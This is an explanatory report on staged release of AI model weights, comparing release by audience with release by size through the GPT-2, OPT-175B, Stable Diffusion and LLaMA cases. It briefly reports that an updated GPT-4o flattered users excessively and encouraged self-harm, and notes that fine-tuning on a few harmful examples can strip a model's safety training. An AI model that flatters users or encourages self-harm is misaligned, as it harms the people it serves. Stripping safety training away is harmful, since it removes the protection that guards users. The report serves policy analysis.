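# Releasing model weights to researchers first: staging by audience compared with staging by model size

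## What it means to release a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer makes an AI model available in steps instead of all at once. Developers do this because nobody can take a model back once people have downloaded it. Staging by size means releasing smaller versions to everyone first and larger versions later. OpenAI made staged release widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text, when it published four versions from smallest to largest over nine months. Other developers have staged by audience, which means releasing the same model to a chosen group first, such as researchers, and to the public later.

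### What a developer hands over

When people download a model, they get essentially a very large file of numbers. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. They determine which output the model produces from an input such as a user's question, according to a 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency. The model learns them by training on a great many examples, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, while OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released in 2022, has 175 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "open-weight" only for models whose weights are publicly available. People often call these models open source, although most of the releases leave out the training data and training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight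 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. They usually change it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. According to NTIA, customising a model this way typically takes much less skill and computing power than training one from scratch. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Holding the weights also gives white-box access, the ability to inspect or alter a model's internal workings, whereas an ordinary user sees only its outputs.

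The alternative is hosted access. The model stays on the developer's computers, and users send inputs and receive outputs through a web page or an API, which lets one program call another. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues note in *Beyond Release* (2025) that a host can authenticate users, limit how much they send, watch for misuse and block an account at any time. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights.

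The difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights matters most when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because downloaded copies keep working. Removing the file from a popular site does not help much either. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which published Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution.

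Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. A developer that waits by mistake loses time and whatever good the model would have done in the meantime, but one that publishes by mistake cannot undo it. Staging is an attempt to learn something, or get something done, before the developer takes that irreversible step.

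### Model size on one axis, audience on the other

The grid below compares the two designs. Its rows are model sizes and its columns are audiences. Each cell lists releases in which that audience had the weights or, in some GPT-2 cases, only a secure way to use the model.

| | Approved researchers or partners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller versions** | LLaMA, 7 to 33 billion parameters | GPT-2 from February 2019; OPT up to 66 billion |
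| **Largest version** | GPT-2 from May 2019; OPT-175B; first stage of Stable Diffusion; LLaMA, 65 billion | GPT-2 from November 2019; Stable Diffusion from its public release |

Staging by size gives everybody a weak version of the model first and a stronger one later. Staging by audience gives the stronger version to vetted researchers first and to everybody later. Vetted researchers are the people or institutions that the developer has approved to hold the weights during the restricted stage, before the general release. A leak occurs when the weights spread beyond this group without the developer's consent.

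In 2019, OpenAI reasoned that language models tend to perform better as they get larger, so the smaller versions were safer to publish. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes using findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones. Staging by size works to the extent that people use a large model roughly as they used a small one. Staging by audience avoids this problem because researchers examine the model that the public will eventually get, but it relies on researchers resembling the public, and they are an unusual sample of it.

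Releases are often staged by both model size and audience. In May 2019 OpenAI published its second-smallest GPT-2 model and began sharing the two largest with partners in the AI and security communities. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) describes a similar release, in which anyone could download seven smaller models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with a 66-billion model to follow, but people who wanted the 175-billion version had to apply.

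Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022, is the closest to a pure case of staging by audience, because it came in one size. But according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, researchers received version 1.3, while the recommended public version, 1.4, had been trained a little more. The company also added a classifier, on by default, that removes images a user may not want, and a licence with terms on ethical and legal use.

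Staging by audience and staging by model size are not fully independent, because a model's size affects who has the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own equipment takes at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more before servers. Stable Diffusion needed under 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card. Publishing a huge model to everyone reaches well-equipped organisations first, and reaches hobbyists mostly through companies that rent out the machines or the model. Publishing a small model comes much closer to reaching everyone directly.

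### Two arrangements that resemble staging by audience

Some developers give researchers the weights and plan nothing further. Meta's language model LLaMA is the standard example. In Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company offered all four sizes under a noncommercial licence, case by case, to academics, to people in government and civil society, and to industrial laboratories. It announced no public stage. The future release that Meta's researchers mention in their paper, *LLaMA* (2023), is of larger models, which is a step along the other axis. An arrangement like this is a permanent researcher-only licence. It may produce excellent research, but there is no later decision about the same weights for that research to inform. (Events overtook the plan, since copies had leaked online by early March 2023.)

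OPT-175B falls somewhere in between. *OPT* (2022) states that Meta AI limited access so that people would measure the model's limitations "first, before broader commercial deployment", which is a reason to release a model in stages. Yet Meta AI's announcement gives no date for a wider release of the largest model and no test that it would have to pass. People commonly list OPT-175B and LLaMA as staged releases, and both are adequate examples for studying how a restricted group works with weights. They are much weaker examples than GPT-2 of a developer using one stage to decide on the next.

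Hosted access for a limited group can also look like releasing weights to researchers first, since in both cases a developer admits a few hundred approved people and keeps everyone else out. But a vetted researcher with a copy of the weights is bound only by an agreement and by goodwill. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, considers restricting downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism because the developer cannot fully monitor whether people pass the files on, though she grants that the restriction is still some barrier. With hosted access, users have no files to pass on and the developer can close their accounts, but they can do less with the model, especially when they can only ask it questions and read its answers.

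Hosted access can still serve as a stage before the weights go out. While Stability AI was giving weights to researchers, it was also testing Stable Diffusion with more than 10,000 beta testers, who were making 1.7 million images a day according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. More recently, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and release preparations.

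Solaiman's 2023 paper is also the source of the best-known map of these options. It arranges release methods on a gradient with six levels:

1. fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
2. gradual or staged release;
3. hosted access, through a simple interface;
4. cloud-based or API access, which allows more research and sometimes fine-tuning;
5. downloadable, where people can get the weights but some components, such as the training data, may be missing;
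6. fully open, with every component available.

Moving down the list towards full openness makes auditing and outside research easier but makes risks harder to control. Gating is a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. The gradient works well for describing a system's level of access on a given day. It works less well for staged release, which it treats as a level of its own even though a staged release moves between levels. Solaiman acknowledges this problem in the case of GPT-2, placing its original release at "staged" but noting that it might count as downloadable today.

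### What a stage is for

Developers give two reasons for staging, usually together: to gather evidence for the next decision and to give people outside the company time to prepare. The Stanford-led report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI as hoping to gain time to test GPT-2 for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Testing for bias is a way to gather evidence, and the other two aims are preparation.

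Evidence from a staged release is useful only if the developer might act on it. OpenAI's stated plan for GPT-2 met this condition in August 2019. The company planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could change the plan. A developer mostly needs to learn the marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release would add beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. A stage yields little useful evidence if nobody is looking for that harm or if the final release date is already fixed.

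Releasing a model in stages can give people time to prepare even when the public release is certain. For example, the defenders of a computer network benefit from getting a capable model a month before attackers do. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 release policy statement by the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to the computer security custom of telling a software maker about a flaw privately, so that it can ship a repair before the flaw becomes public. OpenAI's original argument for holding GPT-2 back was also partly about gaining time. The company conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field longer to discuss the consequences.

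The purposes of staging also favour different stage lengths and audiences. Solaiman observes that substantial research into a system's effects on society generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Thinking Machines wants stages to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant as capabilities advance. A small public model lets ordinary readers get used to machine-written text, which Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues hoped would teach people to mistrust what they read a little more. A restricted stage mainly prepares the people given access, unless they publish their results or build tools for everyone else.

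### How the term has loosened since 2019

OpenAI defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time" in a May 2019 update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company treated "partnership-based sharing" of the larger models as a separate mechanism, so "staged release" originally referred only to staging by model size.

Later definitions of staged release leave out the family of models. NTIA describes it as the gradual release of information and components. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to begin with a closed or structured-access release (controlled use of a model whose weights stay private), and to publish weights only if no substantial harms emerge over a sufficient period. Casper and colleagues use the term for any gradual widening of access before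 a full open release. Thinking Machines sketches a path from hosted use to hosted fine-tuning to open weights, but does not promise that a given model will reach the last step. A reader of a 2026 document can therefore assume that the phrase refers to access, but would still need to check whether anyone outside the developer holds the weights before the final step.

Staged release is also practiced less often than it is recommended, at least according to developers' documentation. Casper and colleagues examined the technical documentation of ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and six image and video generators. They found no mention of staged deployment for any of the sixteen, including Stable Diffusion, though developers may have staged a release without documenting it.

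The four releases that people cite most often differ in what the developer kept back and from whom:

| Model | Year | What the developer held back | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | The three larger versions at first, the largest until November | The public; partners had access to the larger versions from May |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | The 175-billion-parameter version | Everyone except approved researchers |
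| Stable Diffusion | 2022 | The weights of its single size, until the public release | Everyone except approved researchers |
| LLaMA | 2023 | All four sizes | Everyone except approved researchers |

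## Releasing larger and larger models: GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest of the model's four versions and withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI worried that people would use large language models to write deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as misleading news articles, impersonations, fake social media posts and phishing emails. It did not announce any stages at the time, and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the company revised its position in May and planned to release the larger versions in order of size.

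| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published | What it did before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text | Watched forums, spoke with other laboratories |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector of machine-written text | Shared the two larger versions with partners, studied detection and bias |
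| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, a template for sharing agreements | Compared the sizes with its partners, trained a stronger detector |
| November | 1.5 billion | The stronger detector, an updated report | |

(Documents from early 2019 give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but they refer to the same models.)

For the May step, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help this took, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried more risk of misuse than the smallest one but substantially less than the largest, and that many groups could already train something comparable. The decision therefore rested on a judgement about how risk grows with size as well as on three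 months of observing the public response.

The public stages produced plenty of evidence of benefits, since people who build something useful tend to advertise it, but evidence of harm was much harder to find. Developers used the published versions to complete code, correct grammar and write poetry, and OpenAI took this variety as a reason to expect more from larger versions.

### Watching for misuse

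OpenAI looked for misuse by reading websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. In their 2019 report on the release, Solaiman and colleagues sorted people who might misuse the model into three tiers. The bottom tier had little skill and few resources, and might act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier could program well enough to build a product such as a spam tool. The top tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those sponsored by states.

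OpenAI found people on the forums talking about misusing GPT-2, but nobody doing it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI attributed most of it to the press coverage in February. These people showed little understanding of machine learning. Only a few described explicit plans, and OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code. Some developers built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord. OpenAI thought these bots could be abused, because many malicious groups organise on such sites, but expected that turning them into a working operation would be slow. In November, OpenAI reported some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or instances of misuse.

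This method covers only the lower two tiers, because skilled groups rarely plan in public. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to tracking those groups, so it relied on governments, specialist companies and outside researchers. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

OpenAI kept monitoring for misuse after the last release, which helps show whether the low level of misuse in the early stages continued once everyone had the largest model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports fewer experiments with misuse after the first wave in spring 2019 and no successful deployments. Talk of misuse had risen and fallen with media coverage. OpenAI also consulted professional threat analysts about state-level groups, and reported no discernible change in these groups' operations since GPT-2's release.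 The assessment was that language models might not yet be worth much investment for such groups, because nobody had shown that the models were significantly better than existing ways of producing text.

As far as anyone could see, the forecast from the smaller versions held up for GPT-2. Whether the same inference can be trusted for another model depends on why nobody misused the small ones. A larger model would change little if malicious people had no use for machine-written text, but it could remove an obstacle if they held off because the text was too unreliable. The evidence for GPT-2 favours the second explanation. Solaiman and colleagues found that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing template messages out of a language model without close human oversight. OpenAI expected reliability to improve with size, and misuse to become more likely as text became more reliable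 and coherent. The absence of misuse at 355 million parameters was therefore weak evidence, on its own, of what would happen at 1.5 billion.

### Credibility scores and the last release

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain compared the sizes more directly, by showing readers news stories generated by each version. In their first experiments, between July and September 2019, they used only the best of the generated stories, reasoning that a propagandist with some time would do the same. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for real *New York Times* articles. In August, OpenAI described research of this kind as a reason for more caution about releasing language models.

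Selecting the best stories hides much of the difference between models, because even a weak model sometimes writes a good one. Kreps and McCain therefore ran another experiment in October without selecting stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A short program removed unwanted text such as advertisements and unfinished last sentences. About 200 people per version, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, then read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the three ratings and rescaled the total from 1 to 10.

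The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The first increase, of 0.65, was statistically significant, but the second, of 0.19, was not. OpenAI cited this in November as a reason to publish the largest version. People could already download a model that was almost as convincing, so the marginal risk looked small. (It went ahead although another partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.)

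The argument is reasonable, but the study supports it less firmly than the averages suggest. Kreps and McCain found a small difference between the two largest versions, which they expected to become statistically significant with more respondents. The largest version also produced more of the best stories, with 19 of its 200 readers giving full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million version. The average is probably the right measure for someone who floods a website with unedited text, but someone who picks stories by hand benefits from the best ones. All the stories were about one event, and the readers were better educated and more Democratic than Americans in general, which the researchers thought might make them harder to fool. The published version, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), discloses that Brundage was an OpenAI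 employee.

The score of 6.91 was also based on text from a version that was not yet public. OpenAI gave the researchers early access under a non-disclosure agreement. The clearest evidence for the last step of this release by size therefore depended on a small amount of staging by audience.

### Detectors that stopped working on larger models

OpenAI researchers Clark, Radford and Wu also studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's text. They built a deliberately simple detector that classifies a text by its words and word pairs. They tested it on an equal mix of machine-written text and human-written web pages, so guessing would have been right half the time.

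How easily GPT-2's text can be detected depends on how the user draws words from the model. GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word. A user can draw from all of them, which is called sampling at temperature 1, or only from the 40 most likely, a common way to get better text. Text produced the second way is easier to detect, partly because it has fewer proper nouns and more pronouns than human writing.

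| Version | Credibility score, out of 10 | Detector accuracy, all words allowed | Detector accuracy, 40 likeliest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | not in the study | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 6.07 | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Only two versions were public in June 2019. With all words allowed, the detector scored 88.3% on one and 88.9% on the other, so a researcher could easily have concluded that size made no difference. At the next size, accuracy fell by almost 12 percentage points, so the earlier trend had understated the risk. The trend in credibility scores overstated it. If each doubling in size had added as much credibility as the step from 355 to 774 million parameters did, the largest version would have scored about 7.3 rather than 6.91. With only the 40 most likely words allowed, however, the detector's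 accuracy declined slowly and fairly steadily, so a forecast from the small versions would have been nearly right.

OpenAI could see the drop because it held all four versions. In May it also published about 250,000 samples of text for each version and sampling method, including the two versions whose weights it was still withholding. Anyone could therefore test a detector against the largest GPT-2 six months before its release. Publishing samples is an easy way to fill part of the gap left by staging by size, though researchers cannot learn from them what a model writes after fine-tuning or in response to other people's prompts. When OpenAI fine-tuned the largest version on Amazon reviews, the simple detector's accuracy on text generated by choosing each word from the 40 most likely fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. Clark and colleagues attributed about half of that drop to the reviews being shorter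 than web pages.

For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than generate it. It identified the largest version's text with about 95% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues then trained copies of this detector on text from one version of GPT-2 and tested them on text from the others. A copy trained on the smallest version's text was 99.2% accurate on that version but only 85.0% accurate on the largest, with all words allowed in both cases. By contrast, one copy trained on the largest version's text scored between 94.4% and 97.1% on every size and every sampling method. (Its training text came from nucleus sampling, a newer method that draws from a varying number of likely words, and this also helped.)

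The pattern weakens the case for staging by size as a way to help people prepare. A detector built in spring 2019 from the public versions would have worked less well on the largest model, which came out in November and most needed detecting, whereas one built with text from that model could have worked on all four. Even 95% accuracy was too low for OpenAI's purposes. It thought a working system would probably need 99.9% or more, because false alarms add up quickly when a website checks everything its users write. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

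### What the sequence could not show

Each step in the GPT-2 release changed both the model and the date, so the effects of model size are hard to separate from other changes during those nine months. Other researchers developed nucleus sampling, which produced the text that OpenAI's detector found hardest to classify. Adam King, a developer, launched Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could try GPT-2 without installing it. Other groups published their own language models, such as GROVER, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built to generate and detect fake news. If misuse had increased after August, OpenAI could not easily have told whether the cause was the 774-million version, a website that made GPT-2 easier to use, or another group's model. Talk of misuse fell between February and May, but the novelty was also wearing off, and there was no similar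 public without GPT-2 to compare against. The October credibility study avoided this problem by testing all three sizes within two days.

Each stage also reveals only the harms that occur during it. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release, looked back on the decision to withhold the model. He compared it to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Nine months without visible misuse is good evidence that GPT-2 was not immediately useful to spammers, but much weaker evidence about what people would do with similar models once better tools existed.

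The most serious gap in staging by model size comes at the last step, when the public first gets the full model and the developer cannot take it back. People had the 774-million-parameter version for less than three months before the largest came out, and their use of it was evidence about a model half the size. Some findings did carry over, as OpenAI's tests for gender, racial and religious bias found no statistically significant differences between the two largest versions. But the largest was more likely to answer a Bangla prompt in Bangla (though often not in coherent words), whereas the smaller one leaned more towards English. Earlier stages cannot reveal an ability that appears only at the largest size. A developer could shrink the gap by publishing more intermediate sizes, but each extra step gives other people more time to train a copy of the full model.

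### Copies made by outsiders

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, began building such a copy in the spring of 2019. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes the project, which took about 200 hours of his time and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google provided the expensive hardware free through a programme for researchers, and training took about a week. In June he announced that he would publish his 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version. By his account, it was then the largest GPT-2 model the public could download.

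Leahy changed his mind after talking to other researchers, and kept the large model private. It was also much worse than OpenAI's. In *Addendum*, he compares the two on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On a test called LAMBADA, OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and his scored 109.47. He doubted that his copy's text generation was even as dangerous as that of OpenAI's smallest version. He had enough hardware and matched the number of parameters, but this did not guarantee a working copy, because he had to guess at training details that OpenAI had not published. He believed the faults were easy to fix, though, and worried that someone could use his weights as a shortcut to a better model.

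In August 2019, a team at Brown University publicly released the weights of its own 1.5-billion-parameter model. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) reports that two master's students with no experience of language modelling trained it by adapting GROVER's published code. The paper estimates the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The model had similar perplexities to OpenAI's on most tests, so OpenAI's withholding of its full-size model had effectively ended about three months before OpenAI released it.

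The Brown team also argued that withholding large language models slowed defenders, because it thought these models were the best available tools for recognising text from similar models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's transfer tests support part of this argument, since its detectors improved with text from the largest version, but this required only samples of text. The RoBERTa detector also did better than detectors made from GPT-2 models of equal capacity, which weakens the claim that defenders needed the weights themselves.

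By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Most of these groups did not publish full-size weights. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, and the makers of GROVER also staged their releases. This restraint kept a full-size copy from the public for about six months, until the Brown release. The delay was long enough for the partner studies to begin, though OpenAI could not have enforced it. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, therefore treats staged release as dependent on coordination within the field. That coordination was patchy in 2019. OpenAI was largely unable to learn how far other groups' copies had got, and the Brown students tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators with technical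 questions, without success.

By November, other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. In August, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, had told MIT Technology Review that staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

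The Brown copy also changed what OpenAI's last months of monitoring measured. From late August, anyone could download a full-size model, so the lack of visible misuse in September and October was evidence about that model as well as the 774-million version. OpenAI had neither planned nor controlled the full-size release. To make the copy, the students had to rebuild GPT-2's unpublished training data from web pages linked on Reddit, and they published the result as OpenWebText. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in April 2023.

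Replication has since become far cheaper at these sizes. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed how to train a model like the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). A stage based on size can last only while the larger model is expensive or difficult for others to build. In 2019 building one took two students with donated computing power about six months.

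## How developers have chosen who gets the weights first

OpenAI based its case for publishing the full GPT-2 in November 2019 partly on work by outsiders who already had access to it. Giving researchers access before the public takes up to six steps. Researchers apply or the developer approaches them, and those who pass the developer's screening accept a licence and download the weights. They then report what they find, and the developer decides whether to widen access. The early steps determine who holds the model during the restricted stage, and whether the developer learns anything from that stage depends on the last two.

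Across four releases from 2019 to 2023, developers kept some kind of check on applicants but stopped requiring recipients to report back as the number of applicants and recipients grew. OpenAI made individual agreements with four institutions for GPT-2 in 2019. Meta had approved 668 entities for OPT-175B by late July 2022, and Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to about 1,000 researchers that August. In 2023, Meta received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA.

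### Who could apply, and what the developer checked

Each GPT-2 partner had its own research question. Besides the credibility study at Cornell University and the work on extremist propaganda at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, Solaiman and colleagues describe projects at two other universities. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's text after someone fine-tunes the model on specialised writing, and whether a detector for one language model works on another. The partnerships required extensive negotiation, and some of the talks apparently failed, since OpenAI thanked prospective partners "regardless of whether we ended up partnering".

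Meta replaced negotiation with an application form. When it announced OPT-175B on 3 May 2022, it invited requests from academics, from people in government and civil society, and from industrial research laboratories. By 26 July, Meta (2022) reported, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for the model. The company gave high priority to applicants who did three things:

1. linked to their earlier publications;
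2. used an email address from an academic institution or an industrial research laboratory;
3. described their intended research in detail.

Staff also checked by hand that the information on each request form was consistent and accurate before the applicant received a download link.

These checks mostly establish who the applicant is. Publications and an institutional address are good evidence that someone is a real researcher with a reputation to lose, and a detailed plan suggests a serious request. But none of the three criteria concerns how the applicant would store the weights or who else in the laboratory could copy them. Meta also did not say it would favor proposals to study misuse, so a protein designer could rank as high as an expert on disinformation. People in government and civil society were eligible but could not meet the email criterion as Meta worded it, which is one reason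 people have called such criteria unfair.

By the same date, Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. It did not say what kind of organisation the remaining 290 or so were. The published figures are not enough to calculate the approval rate, which could have been much higher than the 15% or so obtained by dividing 668 by 4,500. The 668 are entities, while the 4,500 include both individuals and institutions, so twenty people at one university could appear as twenty requests and a single approved entity. Meta was also still rolling out access gradually, so some applicants may have been waiting for an answer.

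Stability AI developed Stable Diffusion with partners that included CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich. During the restricted stage, CompVis offered three saved versions of the model, numbered 1.1 to 1.3, on request for academic research, according to its *README from CompViz/stable-diffusion*. CompVis called this an experiment in "safe and community-driven publication". Neither the README nor Stability AI's announcement lists criteria for approval. The news site ActuIA put the number of researchers at about 1,000, and ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) put it at just over 1,000.

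For LLaMA, Meta invited the same groups as for OPT-175B and promised to decide case by case (Meta, 2023). According to an unofficial copy of the application form, Hugging Face's *LLaMA is a model reserved for research*, Meta would review each applicant's use case and use the answers solely to assess eligibility. If the copy is accurate, Meta did not plan to use the answers to track what people did with the model afterwards.

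When Meta (2023) announced LLaMA's successor in July 2023, it reported more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA, over twenty times as many as for OPT-175B a year earlier. It did not say how many it had approved. At ten minutes per request, screening the 4,500 for OPT-175B would take one person about four and a half months of full-time work, and screening the 100,000 for LLaMA would take more than eight years. A company the size of Meta could afford the staff time, but it would probably have to either hire a screening team or check each request much less carefully.

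### What recipients agreed to

OpenAI's Software Access Agreement, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise, allowed each partner to use the model only for approved uses listed in an exhibit specific to that partner. The partner could not use the model commercially, give it to any third party or publish derivative works without permission. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited. Access ended automatically after an agreed evaluation period.

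Recipients of Meta's model weights accepted a standard licence. Meta's *OPT-175B LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2022) and *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* are almost identical. Both grant a free, revocable right to use the model for non-commercial research, and both prohibit military, nuclear, surveillance and biometric uses of the model and its outputs. The LLaMA version has a longer section on export controls, which bars users from hiding their location with a proxy server. Neither licence has an end date.

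Meta's licences were also looser than OpenAI's agreement about passing the model on. Recipients could not transfer the licence, but they could reproduce and distribute the software for their own non-commercial research if each copy included the licence and a credit line. It is unclear from the text whether this allowed a researcher to send the weights to a colleague who had never applied, which OpenAI's agreement clearly prohibited.

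The OPT release shows how little a licence contributes to restricting access. Meta AI staged the release by both size and audience, making the smaller models public and giving the 175-billion-parameter model only to approved applicants. It released the smaller models so that researchers could study the effect of scale by comparing models trained on the same data with similar settings, not as a trial run. Every size came under the OPT-175B licence, so an anonymous person who downloaded the 30-billion-parameter model accepted the same terms as a professor approved for the largest one. But Meta had checked the professor's form and knew whom to contact if something went wrong.

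All these contracts let the developer withdraw permission. OpenAI or its partner could end their agreement with 30 days' written notice. Meta could end its licences at any time, and a breach ended them automatically. Ending an agreement doesn't remove the files from a recipient's computer, and neither Meta's licences nor OpenAI's published summary mentions deleting copies. The contracts were of limited use in restricting access, since the weights of both Stable Diffusion and LLaMA leaked during their restricted stages.

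Approval also did not guarantee that a researcher could run the model. Meta's code needed 16 specialised processors to run OPT-175B. *GPT-Free*, an article published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI, who would have loved to use the model but noted that few research laboratories had the infrastructure for it. The 668 approved entities are therefore an upper limit on the number that tested it. LLaMA was much easier to use. According to *LLaMA*, its 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single processor and did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks. These advantages probably explain some of the extra demand. Approved LLaMA users were also more likely to have run the model, and anyone who obtained a copy without approval could run it too.

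### Reporting back

OpenAI's agreement made reporting a condition of access. Partners had to update the company on their research every four weeks and, at the end of the evaluation period, submit a written report describing their work and any key discoveries. They also had to submit any manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which the company could refuse only on safety grounds.

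The arrangement worked in that the findings reached the people making the release decision. The November 2019 report on GPT-2 includes the Cornell and Middlebury studies as appendices, and researchers from both institutions are among its authors. But the arrangement was too close to produce independent evidence. OpenAI chose the partners, saw their papers before anyone else, and wrote the final report with some of them. It could block publication only on safety grounds, which is a real protection, but OpenAI decided what counted as a safety problem.

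Meta's two licences do not require recipients to report findings, only legal claims that arise from using the model. Researchers could report findings on LLaMA voluntarily. A copy of Meta's model card for LLaMA (a short document describing the model and its intended uses) on Hugging Face directs questions and comments to the project's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone can open a public issue. Meta said of OPT-175B that it would refine its release strategy as it received feedback from researchers, but it would hear only what people chose to tell it or publish. A researcher who noticed a dangerous use while working on something else had no obligation to mention it.

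Stability AI got its feedback mainly from its 10,000 or more beta testers rather than from researchers. The testers used the hosted model through Discord, and each made up to about 170 images a day. Stability AI said these images had given it numerous insights. When it announced the public release, it credited data from the beta tests and the community, without singling out the researchers. The host of such a test can see what users do without requiring them to report it, but can't see how people would fine-tune the model or remove a filter once they had the weights.

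| | GPT-2 | OPT-175B | Stable Diffusion | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted stage began | 2019 | May 2022 | August 2022 | February 2023 |
| Recipients | 4 institutions | 668 entities by 26 July 2022 | About 1,000 researchers | Only requests reported: more than 100,000 |
| Selection | Individual negotiation | Three priority criteria and a manual check | On request | Case by case |
| Permitted use | Uses listed for each partner | Non-commercial research | Academic research | Non-commercial research |
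| Required reporting | Update every four weeks, final report, safety review before publication | None | None mentioned in the README | None |
| Other feedback | Joint work with OpenAI | Voluntary | Hosted test with more than 10,000 users | Voluntary, through GitHub |
| What came next | Public release | Meta would refine its approach before considering wider use | Public release after 12 days | A successor open to commercial use |

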